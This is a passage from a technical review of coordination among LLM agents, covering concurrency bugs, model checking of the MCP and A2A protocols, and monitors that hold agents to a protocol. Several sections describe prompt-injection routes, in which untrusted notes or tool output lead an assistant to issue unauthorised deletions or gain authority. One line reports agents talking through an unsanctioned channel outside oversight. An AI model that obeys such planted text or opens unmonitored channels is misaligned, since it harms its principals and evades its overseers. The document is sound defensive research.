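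Khan reproduced the loss with two to-do items. Both disappeared under LangGraph's default last-write-wins rule. Both survived with the project's fix, a reducer, which is a function that combines a new value with the old one instead of replacing it. Khan also used Verus to prove that a reducer that appends every update never loses an update.

But the fix clashed with another component, which had declared the same to-do field with an incompatible type. Removing the reducer brought the original bug back. Both components had to use the same rule for the field. This bug could be found without searching unusual interleavings, because the overwriting step comes later in a normal run.

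Letta, a system that gives agents persistent memory, also lost updates. Khan had four agents add their next steps to one shared block of text, and 18 of 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section.

### How often do agents act on outdated data?

Khan found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from a public collection of agent failures, probably because few of those runs had agents reading and writing shared data in the way this error requires. Khan also examined two frameworks that do let agents share data, LangGraph and Letta, and reports that both refresh the shared state whenever the language model generates text. This leaves little time for one agent to rely on data that another has changed. Khan has not found a framework that keeps an old copy of the shared state throughout a long generation.

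I think this reassurance applies mainly to data that the framework manages. Nothing refreshes what an agent has read from a file or a service through a tool. In the Kubernetes run from the first section, B added the canary after A had listed the services but before A made its repairs. This is stale generation if the list counts as a cell. In Khan's own test, three agents read and wrote a shared workspace through tools, and in 89 of 100 sessions one agent's write made another's read outdated.

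### Does the same input give the same output?

Khan assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. The TLC searches and Verus proofs don't depend on this, because an agent in the formal models can write any value. Khan needs the assumption to interpret detected anomalies. A stale read does harm only if the agent would have acted differently on the current value. A single rerun with the current value would show this if the language model were deterministic, but a random model's answer might change by chance, so it takes many reruns to estimate how much the stale read mattered.

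Real language models are not fully deterministic, even when they always choose the most likely next word. But Khan argues that durable-execution engines such as Temporal enforce the assumption of determinism in practice. They recover a long-running program after a crash by deterministic replay, which reruns the program from the start but takes the results of completed steps from a log instead of repeating them. An agent with a logged plan therefore continues with that plan after a crash. Without the log, it might make a new plan that conflicts with actions it has already taken.

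Khan writes that these engines forbid steps with unpredictable results. In Temporal, however, the restriction applies only to the program that decides which step comes next. A step that calls a language model may return anything, and replay reuses the recorded answer. So replay can reproduce what an agent did but can't show what the agent would have done with fresh data, because the log has no model response to that data.

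Khan therefore measured the effect directly, by taking stale reads from the live runs and prompting the agents again with the current value. The results depended heavily on the agent's role:

| Agent's role | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer of a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer resolving a ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor writing a text | 0 of 100 |

The editor wrote much the same thing whatever it had read, so a detector that reports every stale read will raise many alarms about reads that don't affect the work. In a separate test, however, agents had to assign a priority to a ticket, and 150 of 200 decisions changed.

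### What does prevention cost?

In Khan's ticket pipeline, locks raised the cost by 62% with gpt-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they made little difference in the other two tasks. Commit checks increased token use by about 8% in the planning task, with no clear increase elsewhere. When Khan deliberately increased the number of conflicts, each rejected commit led to about one repeated generation.

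These figures understate the overhead of protection because some of the protected runs lost work. In the document task, both methods discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session. A fair comparison would include the resources needed to get that review done.

### S-Bus: checking versions of shared text

S-Bus, an earlier system by Khan, applies commit checks to pieces of shared text. Each piece has a version number, and a server logs which versions an agent fetches. When the agent submits a change, the server checks that every version it logged for that agent is still current. For example, one agent might write a database migration for PostgreSQL while another changes the shared schema to SQLite. The server rejects the migration, and the first agent has to read the new schema and try again.

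Khan also checked this protocol with TLC. A complete search with three agents and three pieces of text covered 20.8 million states, and a search with four agents and tighter limits covered 2.8 million. Neither search found a violation. A separate machine-checked proof covers any number of agents but leaves one basic assumption about functions unproved.

In a live test of S-Bus, four agents planned data pipelines for eight kinds of business. With its check switched off, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated version of another agent's text, compared with none of 638 when the check was on. PostgreSQL and Redis gave the same protection in separate tests, so the main advantage of S-Bus is that agents don't have to declare what they have read.

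The server can log only what agents fetch. In one experiment, 73.9% of references to shared text came from an agent's memory of the conversation rather than a fetch in the same step. The log still contains most of the earlier fetches, so the server can often detect that the remembered text is out of date. However, an agent can fetch the latest version and still write from the old one. Khan tried an add-on that fetched the latest version without making the language model rewrite its answer. The check passed, but the final text was as corrupted as with no check.

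S-Bus can make results worse when all the agents write to a single text. Another language model judged the final text contradictory in every run with S-Bus's check, compared with 85.6% of runs without it. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other, while unprotected writes erased some contributions.

### CoAgent: notifying agents instead of stopping them

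Lyu and colleagues argue that the two standard database methods, two-phase locking and optimistic concurrency control, both work poorly for agents. With two-phase locking, a transaction keeps its locks until it finishes. Agents read widely at the start, so two of them soon hold read locks on the same objects. If each then tries to write to an object the other has read, they deadlock. With optimistic concurrency control, agents work without locks and the system checks for conflicts at the end, when a conflict can mean discarding minutes of work.

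Optimistic control has to keep writes private until the check, and locking has to undo one agent's writes after a deadlock. A live Kubernetes cluster cannot do either by itself, because each command takes effect immediately.

CoAgent ranks the agents before they start and lets them work at the same time. The result should match what they would have produced by working one after another in that order. If an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-priority agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. Notifications go only from higher-priority agents to lower-priority ones. If they went both ways, an agent that sets x to half of y and another that sets y to half of x could keep correcting each other forever.

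If writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them with a reversal script that comes with each tool, then reapplies them in the right order. Emails and payments can't be reversed, so CoAgent holds them back until all higher-priority agents have finished.

The canary case shows how the methods differ:

| Method | Time | Canary's image | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 seconds | correct | no conflict |
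| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | faulty | neither agent noticed the conflict |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 seconds | correct | the agents deadlocked and B started again |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 seconds | correct | B failed the final check and started again |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | correct | B received a notification and replaced the image |

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks they had designed to conflict, with ten trials each. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time and used 15% more tokens. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic control was slower than running one agent at a time and used 83% more tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly.

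CoAgent's results were correct about 5% less often than those of agents working one at a time. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notification and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that CoAgent's results are serializable but don't model-check it, and the proof assumes that agents always respond correctly to notifications. A realistic TLA+ model would need a step in which an agent ignores a notification, and TLC could then find executions that match no serial order. TLC could still check the rules that CoAgent's own program enforces, such as holding back a payment until the higher-priority agents have finished.

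## What has model checking found in public agent protocols?

Agents built by different companies need published rules for working together, and two such protocols are now widely used. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which covers how an agent uses tools and data, in November 2024. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which covers how one agent hands work to another, in April 2025. More than 150 organisations back A2A. In August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, announced that A2A was joining MCP there (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

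### A task as a small state machine

An agent that accepts work over A2A doesn't have to reveal its tools, its memory or its plan. The agent that delegated the work follows it through the state of a task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines eight states, plus a placeholder for "unknown":

| State | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | active | the agent has acknowledged the task |
| Working | active | the agent is processing it |
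| Input required | interrupted | the agent needs more information |
| Authentication required | interrupted | someone has to authenticate first |
| Completed | terminal | the task finished successfully |
| Failed | terminal | the task ended with an error |
| Canceled | terminal | the task stopped before completion |
| Rejected | terminal | the agent decided not to do it |

A task can't leave a terminal state. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that trying to cancel a finished task or send it another message produces a specific error. This settles a common race, in which a client cancels a task just as the agent completes it. The task ends as canceled or completed, depending on which happens first, and if it completes first, the client receives the error.

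These rules apply to each task separately, so several tasks can still deadlock. By default, a client that sends a message waits until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state. If agent A delegates a task to B, B delegates part of it back to A, and each agent handles only one task at a time, A and B wait for each other even though both tasks are in legal states.

The A2A specification also does not define how agents negotiate, resolve conflicts or seek consensus, according to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026). In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 18 agent protocols they examined had good rules for delivering and formatting messages, but few for clarifying a request or verifying a result. Developers can add such rules through A2A's extension mechanism, which even allows new state machines, according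 to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026). A check of the basic protocol would not cover these additions.

*μACP* (2026) introduces a smaller protocol and reports a machine-checked proof of agreement, meaning that agents using it choose at most one value even if some crash. MCP and A2A, by contrast, were already in use when outside researchers began to model them.

### From specification text to a test

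Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, present AgentThread, which turns a written specification into TLA+ and then tests the results on real software. They applied it to MCP, A2A and three other protocols in six steps:

1. The researchers collect the specification, data formats, examples and code. If these disagree, the rules in the text take precedence over the data formats, and the data formats over the code.
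2. With software assistance, they extract the clauses that affect behaviour or safety. Each clause gets a label for its strength ("must", "should", "may" or "not specified") and a link to its source. A validator rejects a clause if the passage it cites isn't in the document.
3. They turn the clauses into typed records, which are entries with fixed fields. A transition record lists who acts, under what conditions and what changes. A property record contains a safety condition and its basis in the text.
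4. A compiler translates the transitions into TLA+ actions and the properties into invariants. It keeps the protocol's own actions separate from outside events, such as an expiring credential, and from an attacker's actions.
5. TLC checks each invariant in a separate run, because a single run would stop at the first violation.
6. A handwritten adapter replays the counterexample on the protocol's software development kit (SDK), the library that programmers use to add the protocol to their own programs. If there is nothing to run because a safeguard doesn't exist, the researchers confirm its absence in the code.

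For MCP, this produced 37 clauses, 11 transitions and seven properties. One property is that a session's credential stops working when the session closes. TLC found an execution in which a session opens and closes but its credential remains valid. No attacker is involved. A careful reader could have found the gap without a model checker, since the specification recommends limiting a credential's lifetime but doesn't require anyone to revoke it. The search is more useful when a violation depends on a combination of several actions, and its counterexample also provides a script for the replay.

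The replay is worth doing even for simple cases. A violation involving MCP sessions appeared in the model but not in the running software, because the underlying web layer compensated for the missing rule.

### When the text has two readings

If a clause has more than one legitimate reading, AgentThread gives the model one branch for each, and TLC explores them all. Suppose a protocol requires an agent to stop when a client cancels a task, but leaves open whether it may finish a tool call that it has already started. The model then contains a choice:

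```
either stop at once
or     finish the current tool call, then stop
end either
```

The invariant might be that a canceled task makes no further changes. If the invariant holds when the agent always takes the first branch but fails when the agent takes the second, the clause needs clarification. If the invariant held under both readings, the ambiguity would not affect this property.

This notation is the same as for an agent's decisions, but a programmer normally picks one reading of the clause and keeps it. The model above can switch readings from one task to the next, which could produce false alarms. Fixing each program's reading in the model's initial state would avoid them and still cover two programs that interpret the clause differently.

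Zheng and colleagues sort each counterexample into one of three groups:

| Fault | What the counterexample means |
|---|---|
| Specification | the protocol's rules allow an unsafe execution |
| Model | the model contains behaviour that the sources don't support |
| Clarity | the text doesn't determine which behaviour is correct |

Replay then adds evidence about the software. The software may break a rule in the specification, or both may allow the unsafe behaviour. Keeping model faults separate is sensible because they were also common in Specula's results.

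### What the 35 findings mean

The researchers applied 11 security checks to each of the five protocols, which makes 55 combinations. They report 35 specification-level findings:

| Protocol | Used for | Findings | Confirmed in software | Passed | Not applicable or not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | tools and data | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | delegation between agents | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
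| Agent Network Protocol | identity and networking | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | messages between agents | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Client Protocol | coding agents in editors | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The researchers also ran 80 implementation tests. Several tests can support one finding, so these are not 80 separate faults. The number of confirmed findings is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers' summary of the tests lists eight more than the table does, six for the Agent Client Protocol and two for the Agent Network Protocol.

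A finding doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke a rule. Zheng and colleagues distinguish binding requirements, recommendations, and properties that they added themselves because they think a secure protocol should have them. The nine confirmed findings for MCP and A2A divide as follows:

| Basis of the property | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Binding requirement | cleaning of tool output | none |
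| Recommendation | user consent, logging, credentials | none |
| Added by the researchers | proof of a tool's claimed abilities | limits on delegation, user consent, logging, credentials |

Only one of the nine breaches a binding requirement. MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, meaning to remove or neutralise harmful content, but the SDK does not do this. Three official example servers also passed on all 11 planted instructions unchanged, so the problem remains even if sanitising is the job of the people who write servers rather than of the SDK. The tests did not measure how often a language model would obey the instructions.

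The four A2A findings are arguments for a stricter protocol. They concern rules missing from the specification, so a company that uses A2A can't complain that the software violates it. The company may still care about the findings a great deal, since a missing rule can do as much damage as a broken one.

The checks that passed cover only small models. For example, TLC checked MCP with three sessions, three tools, eight messages and at most 12 operations per execution.

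### Safe separately, unsafe together

Two protocols can each satisfy an invariant that their combination violates. Suppose an archive has an owner, who may request that records be deleted, and visitors, who may only leave notes. One protocol carries the notes and another carries orders to the archive. The invariant is that every deletion originates from a request by the owner.

In the notes protocol, anyone can leave a note, but no message deletes anything, so the invariant holds. In the orders protocol, the archive accepts orders only from an assistant the owner has authorized to delete records. The assistant in this model receives requests only from the owner, so the invariant holds too.

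Now the same assistant uses both protocols. A visitor leaves a note asking for a deletion, the assistant turns the note into an order, and the archive deletes the record. Each message is valid under its own protocol, but the visitor had no authority to request the deletion. The archive can't detect this because the order carries the assistant's identity, not the visitor's.

Neither of the separate models includes the step in which an agent treats a note as an order, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the combined system. A conventional program could keep notes and orders strictly apart, but a language model reads both as text in the same context, so a model of the combined system has to include that step.

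One fix is to have the owner sign each request for a specific deletion and have the archive check the signature. If the assistant misunderstands a note, it still can't produce the owner's signature.

AgentThread checks for such failures by joining two protocol models with a bridge, the program or agent that carries information between them. The bridge has a list of rights, such as reading a tool's output or delegating a task, so a counterexample also shows which right made the failure possible. The researchers built eight combinations, including some that link two systems using the same protocol, and TLC found violations of 30 of the 43 security conditions they checked.

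When MCP was combined with A2A, seven of nine conditions failed. In one counterexample, untrusted text from a tool influences the bridge, and an agent ends up with more authority than it originally received. Neither protocol's log contains the whole sequence. Combinations with the Agent Network Protocol also failed. That protocol verifies participants' identities, but a verified sender can still pass on harmful text or exceed its authority.

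Most of this evidence comes from models. The researchers tested only two of the eight combinations against real software, one of them mostly by inspecting code. They did not test MCP with A2A this way. A company might avoid some of these failures by giving its bridge stricter rules, but it would have to write those rules itself. Zheng and colleagues found no protocol that makes anyone responsible for the security of a bridge.

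### An earlier version of the same work

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) reported similar findings three months before AgentThread. The two studies share their first two authors, their 11 checks, the number of clauses extracted from MCP and the method of replaying counterexamples. *AgentRFC* also promises a "complete version" with full details. AgentThread is almost certainly that version, or an extension of it, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

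| | AgentRFC, March 2026 | AgentThread, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification-level findings | 33 | 35 |
| Implementation tests | 42 | 80 |
| Combinations modelled | 5 | 8 |
| Conditions violated in combinations | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

In the last row, the percentage of conditions violated falls from 95% to 70%, but this figure depends mostly on which conditions the researchers chose to check and doesn't measure how risky combinations are. *AgentThread* rechecks the five combinations from *AgentRFC*, now with 29 conditions, and exactly 20 fail. The researchers seem to have added conditions that hold, including some controls to confirm that the bridge behaves as intended.

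*AgentRFC* also shows how much can depend on the exact form of an invariant. Its condition on delegation is that, for any two different agents $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{delegated}(a,b) \subseteq \text{original rights}(a).$$

Suppose A starts with the right to read a file and B starts with no rights. A gives the right to B, and B passes it on to C. This violates the condition because B didn't have the right originally, even though C can now do no more than A could. Some organisations would want to forbid this, while others would consider it ordinary delegation, so a counterexample to this formula is a security problem only for the first group.

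### Protocols that change after the check

AgentThread's results apply to the particular versions it tested, including version 0.3.25 of A2A's SDK. The first stable A2A specification came out in March 2026, and a later study of it suggests that problems with delegation remain. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions from the specification, then looked for attacks that remain possible when everyone follows every rule and uses every optional safeguard. They confirmed 11 weaknesses, including that an agent at the end of a chain of delegations can't verify who made the original request, much like the archive in the example above.

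The system did not run an exhaustive search with TLC, and the researchers rejected four of its 15 distinct findings as false alarms. The state machine still seems to have helped. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked for attacks, all nine it proposed were wrong.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced in July that the new version of MCP has no sessions, so AgentThread's findings about closing a session apply to an older design. A server that needs to keep state between calls can now issue an identifier, which the language model passes back with the next call. This makes servers easier to run but leaves part of the coordination to the agent. A TLA+ model of such a server would have to let the agent return an old identifier or one that belongs to another task, and an ordinary program would have to check the identifier.

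## What keeps running agents within the checked protocol?

A search or a proof covers running agents only if every coordination step they take is one that the model allows. Some of TraceFix's agents deadlocked under verified protocols because they took permitted steps in the wrong order. Developers can hold agents to a protocol by four means of increasing strength. A short exchange between two agents and a publishing program shows how they differ:

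1. The writer sends a draft to the reviewer.
2. The reviewer replies "approve" or "reject".
3. The writer sends the publisher "publish" after an approval or "drop" after a rejection.

### From prompts to programs

The weakest way to keep agents within the protocol is to instruct them in the prompt. Any agent can still send any message to any other agent, so the protocol holds only as long as the language models follow the instructions.

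A channel monitor, like TraceFix's, checks only that each operation uses a permitted channel, resource and message type. It would stop the reviewer from writing to the publisher, but it accepts any permitted message at any time. The writer has three permitted messages ("draft", "publish" and "drop"), so the monitor accepts nine different sequences of two messages from it. The protocol allows only two of them: "draft" then "publish", and "draft" then "drop".

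Xia and colleagues propose extending TraceFix with a position monitor, which also records which step each agent has reached. After sending the draft, the writer can only receive the verdict, and if the verdict is "reject", the writer can then only send "drop".

The strongest way to keep agents within the protocol is to give each participant a local program that carries out the protocol and calls the language model only for content. The writer's program gets a draft from the model, sends it, waits for the verdict and sends the third message. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) recommends this design, in which ordinary code determines the order of the steps.

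| What goes wrong | Prompt | Channel monitor | Position monitor | Local programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sends "publish" to the publisher | possible | prevented | prevented | prevented |
| The writer sends "publish" before the verdict | possible | possible | prevented | prevented |
| The writer sends "publish" after "reject" | possible | possible | prevented | prevented |
| The writer receives the verdict and stops | possible | possible | possible | prevented |
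| The reviewer approves a bad draft | possible | possible | possible | possible |

A position monitor is enough for a safety invariant if it covers every route the agents use to coordinate, because their messages then always follow an execution of the model. Local programs mainly help with progress, because a monitor can refuse a step but can't make an agent take one.

### Tracking an agent's position

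Sikaroudi's system Concordat tracks a single agent's position in this way and offers the agent only the tools allowed at its current step. The developer specifies the state in which each tool is legal and the state that follows. Concordat rejects any protocol with a dead end, a state from which no final state is reachable. In an early run, a model treated a result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list, so the prompt now includes an explanation that the tools change.

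Sikaroudi tested agents on 50 airline tasks in which any change required an explicit "yes" from the customer. The simulated customers at first refused to give one and told the agent to get on with the task. When the rule was only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs and GPT-4.1 in 13 of 50.

Concordat's count of zero violations follows from its design, because the same keyword test unlocks the tools and counts the violations. That test would also accept "yes, but not that one" as confirmation. The prompted agents' failures are more informative, and the benchmark's scoring missed many of them. In the first series with Haiku, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as expected.

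A program can also control when an agent's output becomes available to others. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which developers decide which rules stay in the prompt and which a program enforces. An agent's output starts as a proposed value, becomes validated when it passes checks of its format and source, and becomes committed when it satisfies a further policy, such as approval by a person. If an earlier value changes, XFlow can invalidate the values that depend on it.

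### How ZipperGen derives local programs

Local programs are hard to write by hand because every receive needs a matching send in every branch. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, avoid this difficulty by generating all the programs from one global workflow. Their system, ZipperGen, has a small language of messages, actions, sequences, branches and loops.

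An action may call a language model, a tool or a person. ZipperGen treats each action as opaque, so the workflow specifies the types of its inputs and outputs but not how it produces the outputs. Each branch and loop has a named owner, and only that participant decides which way it goes.

This is the paper's review example in plain words:

```
Planner makes a plan and decides whether it needs review
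if it needs review (owner: Planner):
    Planner sends the plan to Reviewer
    Reviewer writes a critique and sends it to Orchestrator
else:
    Planner records that it skipped the review
Planner sends the plan to Executor
Executor carries out the plan and sends the result to Orchestrator
Orchestrator writes a summary from the critique and the result
```

Projection then derives each participant's local program by keeping only that participant's part of the workflow. A message from Planner to Executor becomes a send in Planner's program and a receive in Executor's, and it does not appear in the other two programs.

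Branches need more than this, as Orchestrator's part shows. If Executor's result arrives first, Orchestrator can't determine whether a critique is coming, because only Planner has that information. If Orchestrator always waits for a critique, it waits forever when Planner has skipped the review. If it processes whatever arrives first, it may handle the result before the critique, which the workflow doesn't allow. This can easily happen, because Executor may finish before Reviewer has opened the plan.

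ZipperGen therefore adds control messages. The owner of a branch sends its decision to every other participant that appears in either alternative. Orchestrator's program becomes:

```
receive Planner's decision
if the decision is "review": receive the critique from Reviewer
receive the result from Executor
write the summary
```

Reviewer also receives the decision, so it doesn't wait for a plan that will never come. Executor needs no control message because it does the same thing in both cases.

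Loops work the same way, with a new control message in each round. If A tosses a coin until it shows tails and B has to take one step per toss, B can't know when to stop unless A tells it.

### The deadlock-freedom theorem

The main requirement for a workflow to be well typed is that each receiver expects the kind of data its sender provides. Bollig and colleagues prove that any partial execution of a well-typed workflow's projected programs can continue to a complete one, in which every participant has finished and no message remains unread.

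This is stronger than passing TLC's deadlock test. TLC would not report a deadlock if two agents waited for each other forever while a third kept polling for work.

Informally, the theorem is plausible because the earliest unfinished step in the workflow's order can always happen. The participant taking that step has completed every earlier step assigned to it and is ready. If the step is a receive, the matching message has already been sent and is first in its queue. The same argument applies to each remaining step in turn, so the workflow can reach its end.

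The proof is by induction on the structure of the workflow. The hard case is two parts in sequence, because some participants may have begun the second part while others are still in the first. A "zipper lemma" shows that the participants can always complete the first part consistently with whatever has already happened in the second. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has confirmed all the results.

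The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every action returns. If a call to a language model hangs, everyone who needs its output waits.
- The network delivers every message, and messages on the same channel arrive in order.
- The software does what the definitions prescribe. The proof concerns the language and the projection, and the Python implementation follows them without a proof of its own.

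The theorem also establishes only that the team can finish. If the owner of a loop keeps choosing another round, the loop never ends.

Because projection works for every well-typed workflow, the theorem also covers workflows that a language model writes while the system is running. Bollig and colleagues asked six older models to distribute an arithmetic calculation among three workers, ten times each. Three models never produced a valid workflow, even with eight attempts per trial. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten trials. All ten workflows ran to the end, but four gave the wrong answer because they misapplied a rule about division by zero, an error that correct coordination does not prevent.

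### Projection compared with search

Projection avoids state explosion because it never constructs the states. For $n$ participants and a workflow with $|P|$ elements, the local programs together have at most

$$n\,|P| + 2(n-1)\,|P|$$

elements. Ten participants and 50 workflow elements give at most 1,400, and each further participant adds at most 150 rather than multiplying the total.

The theorem doesn't require a bound on the queues, as most TLC searches do. Real queues are finite, but the informal argument still works if a full queue makes the sender wait. Reading the messages already in that queue is an earlier step than the blocked send, so the earliest unfinished step is never the blocked send.

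In return, developers can use only workflows that the language can express. The language has no locks, and each receive names its sender, so a participant can't respond to whichever of two messages arrives first, which TraceFix's protocols often needed to do. Bollig and colleagues list a more flexible order of receives as future work. An action could still take a lock from an outside service, but two such actions could deadlock inside their opaque calls, which would break the assumption that every action returns.

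The theorem also doesn't cover arbitrary invariants. The review example is free of deadlock, but Executor may carry out a plan before Reviewer has read it. Bollig and colleagues chose this so that a review informs the summary without delaying the work. A team that wanted every risky plan reviewed before execution would need a different workflow. If they used this one by mistake, the theorem would not reveal the problem, but TLC would quickly find it given the invariant "no plan that needs review starts before its critique exists". If the workflow puts an action after an approval, with messages linking the two, projection preserves that order.

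*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), a follow-up, adds checks to ZipperGen for conditions that depend on what has happened during the run. In its example, an agent called the committer merges program code once the tests have passed. The committer's program checks that the latest test result to reach it is a pass and is for the current version of the code. To make this possible, every message carries a summary of the events its sender has information about. In the example, this took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

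Such a check is weaker than an invariant on the global state. If a later test has failed but the report is still in transit, the committer merges the code anyway. Bollig proves, again in Lean, that each participant evaluates its condition correctly on the events visible to it, but no local check can take account of a message that hasn't arrived. Preventing the bad merge would require changing the protocol, for example by making the tester stop testing before the committer decides.

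### Session types

Multiparty session types are an older method of the same kind. A global type describes the messages of a whole conversation, and projection turns it into a local type for each participant. A type checker then confirms that each participant's program follows its local type.

Standard versions require participants who aren't told about a choice to behave consistently in every branch. In the review example, Orchestrator first hears from Reviewer in one branch and from Executor in the other, so standard versions would probably reject it unless the author added a message announcing the decision. ZipperGen adds that message automatically, so its projection always works.

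A type checker can't examine a language model either. As Sikaroudi notes, research on session types also offers monitors that enforce a type on an untrusted participant while it runs, much like a position monitor.

### Checking messages in a negotiation

Some systems check the rules only while the agents run and never search the state space. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed such a program to sit between two agents negotiating over A2A. Before delivering each message, it checks the message against a fixed format and a few invariants. For example, turn numbers must increase by one, the deadline can't change, and only the auctioneer may see a sealed bid before the auction closes. The program returns any message that breaks a rule to its sender. Albayaydh and Zhao say they deliberately made this approach much lighter than model checking.

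In their main test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other, so the best deal gave each agent all of its preferred good. Splitting everything evenly achieved only 75% of the best joint value. They ran 30 trials for each combination of model and rules:

| Model | Rules for messages | Trials with a deal | Share of best joint value, when agreed | Standard deviation |
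|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | in the prompt | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | in the prompt and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | none | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | in the prompt | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | in the prompt and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The 90% in the first row is probably too low. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three negotiations counted as failures and found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed.

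With the prompted rules alone, every negotiation ended in a deal. Checking the messages as well made the smaller model's results less variable, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be chance. Checking did not improve either model's average deal much, and the smaller model did little better than an even split. Both models are small by current standards.

A program that checks only messages can't detect whether a bidder in an auction bids its true value, because that value appears only in the bidder's private prompt. In one test, the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was the best strategy. The item went to the right bidder in all 30 auctions with each model, but the winner bid its exact value every time with Llama 4 Scout and only once with Llama 3.1.

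In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao ran out of API quota before they could test the checked version, so this result doesn't show whether checking helps.

Message checks stop forbidden messages during a run, but they don't show whether permitted messages can lead to a deadlock or whether an agent can still finish after a rejection. An exhaustive search of the negotiation protocol could determine both before any agent runs.

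### When strict enforcement blocks the work

Strict enforcement can leave an agent with nothing useful to do, as happened with TraceFix's mediator when tools failed.

Concordat's tests show a milder version of the problem. With Haiku, the enforced agent completed 105 of 128 runs and the prompted agent 112, a difference that could be chance. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the prompted agent completed, the enforced agent had given up and transferred the customer to a person, while the prompted agent had changed the booking without a "yes". Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the prompt, telling the agent to explain the rule and ask again. In the later test with GPT-4.1, the enforced agent completed 22 of 50 tasks and the prompted agent 20. The model had also changed, so the new sentences may not explain the improvement. But a prompt is a sensible place for advice on what to do after a refusal,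 because safety doesn't depend on the agent following it.

Designers can also include failure in the protocol by modeling a tool call that either succeeds or fails, with the failure branch leading to a retry or a request for help. The position monitor will then allow that recovery. But more branches mean more states to search, which is why some of TraceFix's repairs simplified the retries. A monitor that enforced a model with simplified retries would block recovery steps that the real work needs, so the agents might not finish even though they stayed within the verified protocol.

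Calls that never return are harder to handle. A workflow could continue after a time limit, but the answer might still arrive after the other participants have moved on. Bollig and colleagues leave formal treatment of late answers to future work.

### Actions outside the model

None of the four methods covers operations that bypass it. For example, if the writer in the three-message exchange can log in to the website, it can publish the draft while a position monitor still shows the writer waiting for the verdict.

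Local programs have the same weakness if the language model can use tools during a call. *LLM-as-Code* lets the model use any tool a step requires, and ZipperGen's opaque actions can change outside systems in ways the workflow doesn't describe. Two actions that edit the same file can still lose an update, even if every message between their participants follows the workflow.

Agents may even create channels that nobody modelled: about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

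Developers have to restrict what agents can access as well as enforce the protocol. For example, an action that only writes text can run without a terminal, network access or stored passwords.

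## What can safety invariants not establish about agents?

A group of agents that talks forever and never decides satisfies every agreement invariant. This can happen even if a program enforces the whole protocol and the agents cannot bypass it. Safety invariants also cannot establish how often agents make a bad but permitted choice, or whether their decision is right.

### Agents that never decide

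Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested agents on a simple agreement game. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, it proposes a number to all the others with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if everyone holds the same number and at least one agent started with it. No agent benefits from any particular number.

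A few lines of ordinary code could win this game in one round by having every agent choose the lowest starting number. The language models succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs without malicious agents. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failures were timeouts. Adding malicious agents also mainly prevented decisions and rarely led to invalid ones.

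Both models are small, and stronger ones do much better. In *AgentsNet* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three versions of Gemini 2.5 solved 99% to 100% of the consensus tasks, but only 39% to 62% of the tasks in which neighbouring agents had to choose different groups.

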